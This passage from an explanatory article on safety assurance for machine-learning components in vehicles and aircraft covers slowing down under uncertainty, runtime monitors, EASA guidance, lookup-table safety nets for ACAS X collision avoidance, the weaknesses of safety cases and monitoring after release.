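Another option is to change how the vehicle behaves when the network is unsure. For example, the National Academies say that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can. Pai's taxiing figures show how much slowing down could help. At 30 knots, the camera gets 12 images of a sign before the aircraft must begin to stop. At 15 knots, the aircraft needs only about 28 metres to react and brake instead of 66, so it has about 7.4 seconds to detect the sign, enough for 74 images. The extra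 images would help if the network missed the sign because it was small or a truck briefly hid it, but not if there was dirt on the lens.

A runtime monitor can trigger such a fallback by checking during use whether the system is still in the conditions it was designed for. If it isn't, AMLAS calls for a recovery step, such as switching to another component or mode. The National Academies point out that a monitor that uses machine learning will also make errors, as the tests of out-of-distribution detectors confirmed. Where possible, a monitor built from conventional parts, such as satellite positioning, a clock and a rain sensor, is safer because engineers can verify those parts by established methods.

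Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA won't lower a network's assurance level simply because the network is one part of a larger system. The developer has to show in the safety assessment that the other parts catch the network's errors. EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

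### Safety nets for collision avoidance

In the most complete version of this approach, designers find every error in advance and store a correction for each one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

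A large table already lists the right advice for each system across a grid of situations. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the table, then ran them on every grid point. Wherever a network's advice differed from the table, they stored the right advice in a list of exceptions. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the list, the system uses the stored advice; otherwise, it uses the network's.

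The networks were trained and tested on the same data, which would normally invalidate the result. It is acceptable here because the grid contains every input the networks will ever receive, so their performance doesn't have to be estimated from a sample.

The last row of the table below, calculated from the published grid sizes, gives the memory needed to store only the best advice at each point in a plain table, using one byte per point.

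| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |
| Total for the safety net | 4.8 MB | 222.8 MB |
| Plain table of advice | 2.1 MB | 34.8 MB |

With the exceptions added, both systems match the original advice at every grid point. They answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one answer per second.

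Christensen and colleagues compare the memory use with the 4 gigabytes or more that the full ACAS X table would need, and conclude that both safety nets would fit on current aircraft computers. They would, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the simplified systems have far fewer grid points than the full one. The plain table in the last row would give exactly the same advice in less memory and without any network. Each exception in the safety nets takes more than 200 bytes. Christensen and colleagues propose a more compact format that would reduce the second system to about 20 megabytes, which is less than the plain table. The first system would still need more memory than the table for its networks alone.

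The savings could be greater for the full ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network. Christensen and colleagues haven't built that version, and they warn against using their figures to estimate its size.

The guarantee covers only grid points. The grid has 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft, on average 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift that direction by several degrees. An earlier safety net covered whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds. Matching the table also does not show that the table's advice prevents collisions. That needs separate evidence, as it did for the ACAS Xu proofs.

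Christensen and colleagues argue that their method meets several of EASA's objectives by design, including the one on quantifying performance on new inputs. Their reasoning is sound for the grid, because no new inputs exist there, but it doesn't extend to cameras. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are about $10^{30}$ possible black-and-white images, so nobody could run a sign detector on all of them or list the right answers.

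### Weak evidence in a persuasive structure

A safety case can make weak evidence look strong. A reviewer who sees fifty linked claims, each with its own document, may not notice that most depend on one set of recordings from two airports. Wolny and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence of their value. They say the same of many software engineering methods, because good experiments are expensive.

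Paterson and colleagues also report a criticism of AMLAS by other researchers, who found that its claims rely heavily on the word "sufficient". A developer argues that the system is sufficiently safe because the training data are sufficiently good and the network is sufficiently correct. A reviewer can't judge these claims one at a time, since how good the data must be depends on how good the network is. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise metrics for the safety requirements is still an open question. Numerical pass marks make claims about performance less vague, but no comparable number exists for whether a list of hazards is complete.

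Independent review is one answer to the objection, provided the reviewer has enough access to challenge the evidence. EASA advises authorities to ask what they can examine directly and what needs independent assessment. An outside team that records its own taxiway encounters would provide a much better check than one that rereads the developer's report. Wolny and colleagues also propose publishing an example safety case so that anyone can raise counterarguments to it. That could help reviewers learn which arguments tend to fail.

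Developers can also write their doubts into the safety case. For each step of the argument, they state what would make it false and how they would find out. The sign detector in the earlier example met its limit only where low sun was rare. If the safety case states the assumed share of low sun, a reviewer can check it against flight records. This doesn't help with problems that nobody has thought of.

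Monitoring after release can reveal some hazards that earlier analysis missed. AMLAS includes monitoring of the network's performance during use and of changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the original requirements unsuitable. When developers applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, an error that a test counting only correct diagnoses would have missed.

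Monitoring could work quickly for the taxiway detector. An airline with 500 flights a day passes about 1,000 No Entry signs a day, so it would collect 15,000 encounters in about two weeks. If the detector missed one sign in 1,000, five times the limit, the airline could expect about one miss a day. It could find the misses by comparing the alerts with an airport map, because No Entry signs stay in one place.

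Monitoring finds a fault only after people have been exposed to it. That is tolerable when pilots are also watching for signs of the fault, but not when a single failure could destroy an aircraft. Monitoring is also too slow to confirm the strictest limits. Even a fleet that flew 3 million hours a year would need 1,000 years to confirm a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

Wolny and colleagues describe a gradual release that limits this exposure. A company starts with a few vehicles and a human supervisor in each, as robotaxi companies have done. It adds vehicles and reduces supervision as road data confirm the assumptions in the safety case. The company would have to decide in advance which results would make it stop or go back a stage, and how much of the earlier data still counts after it retrains the network.
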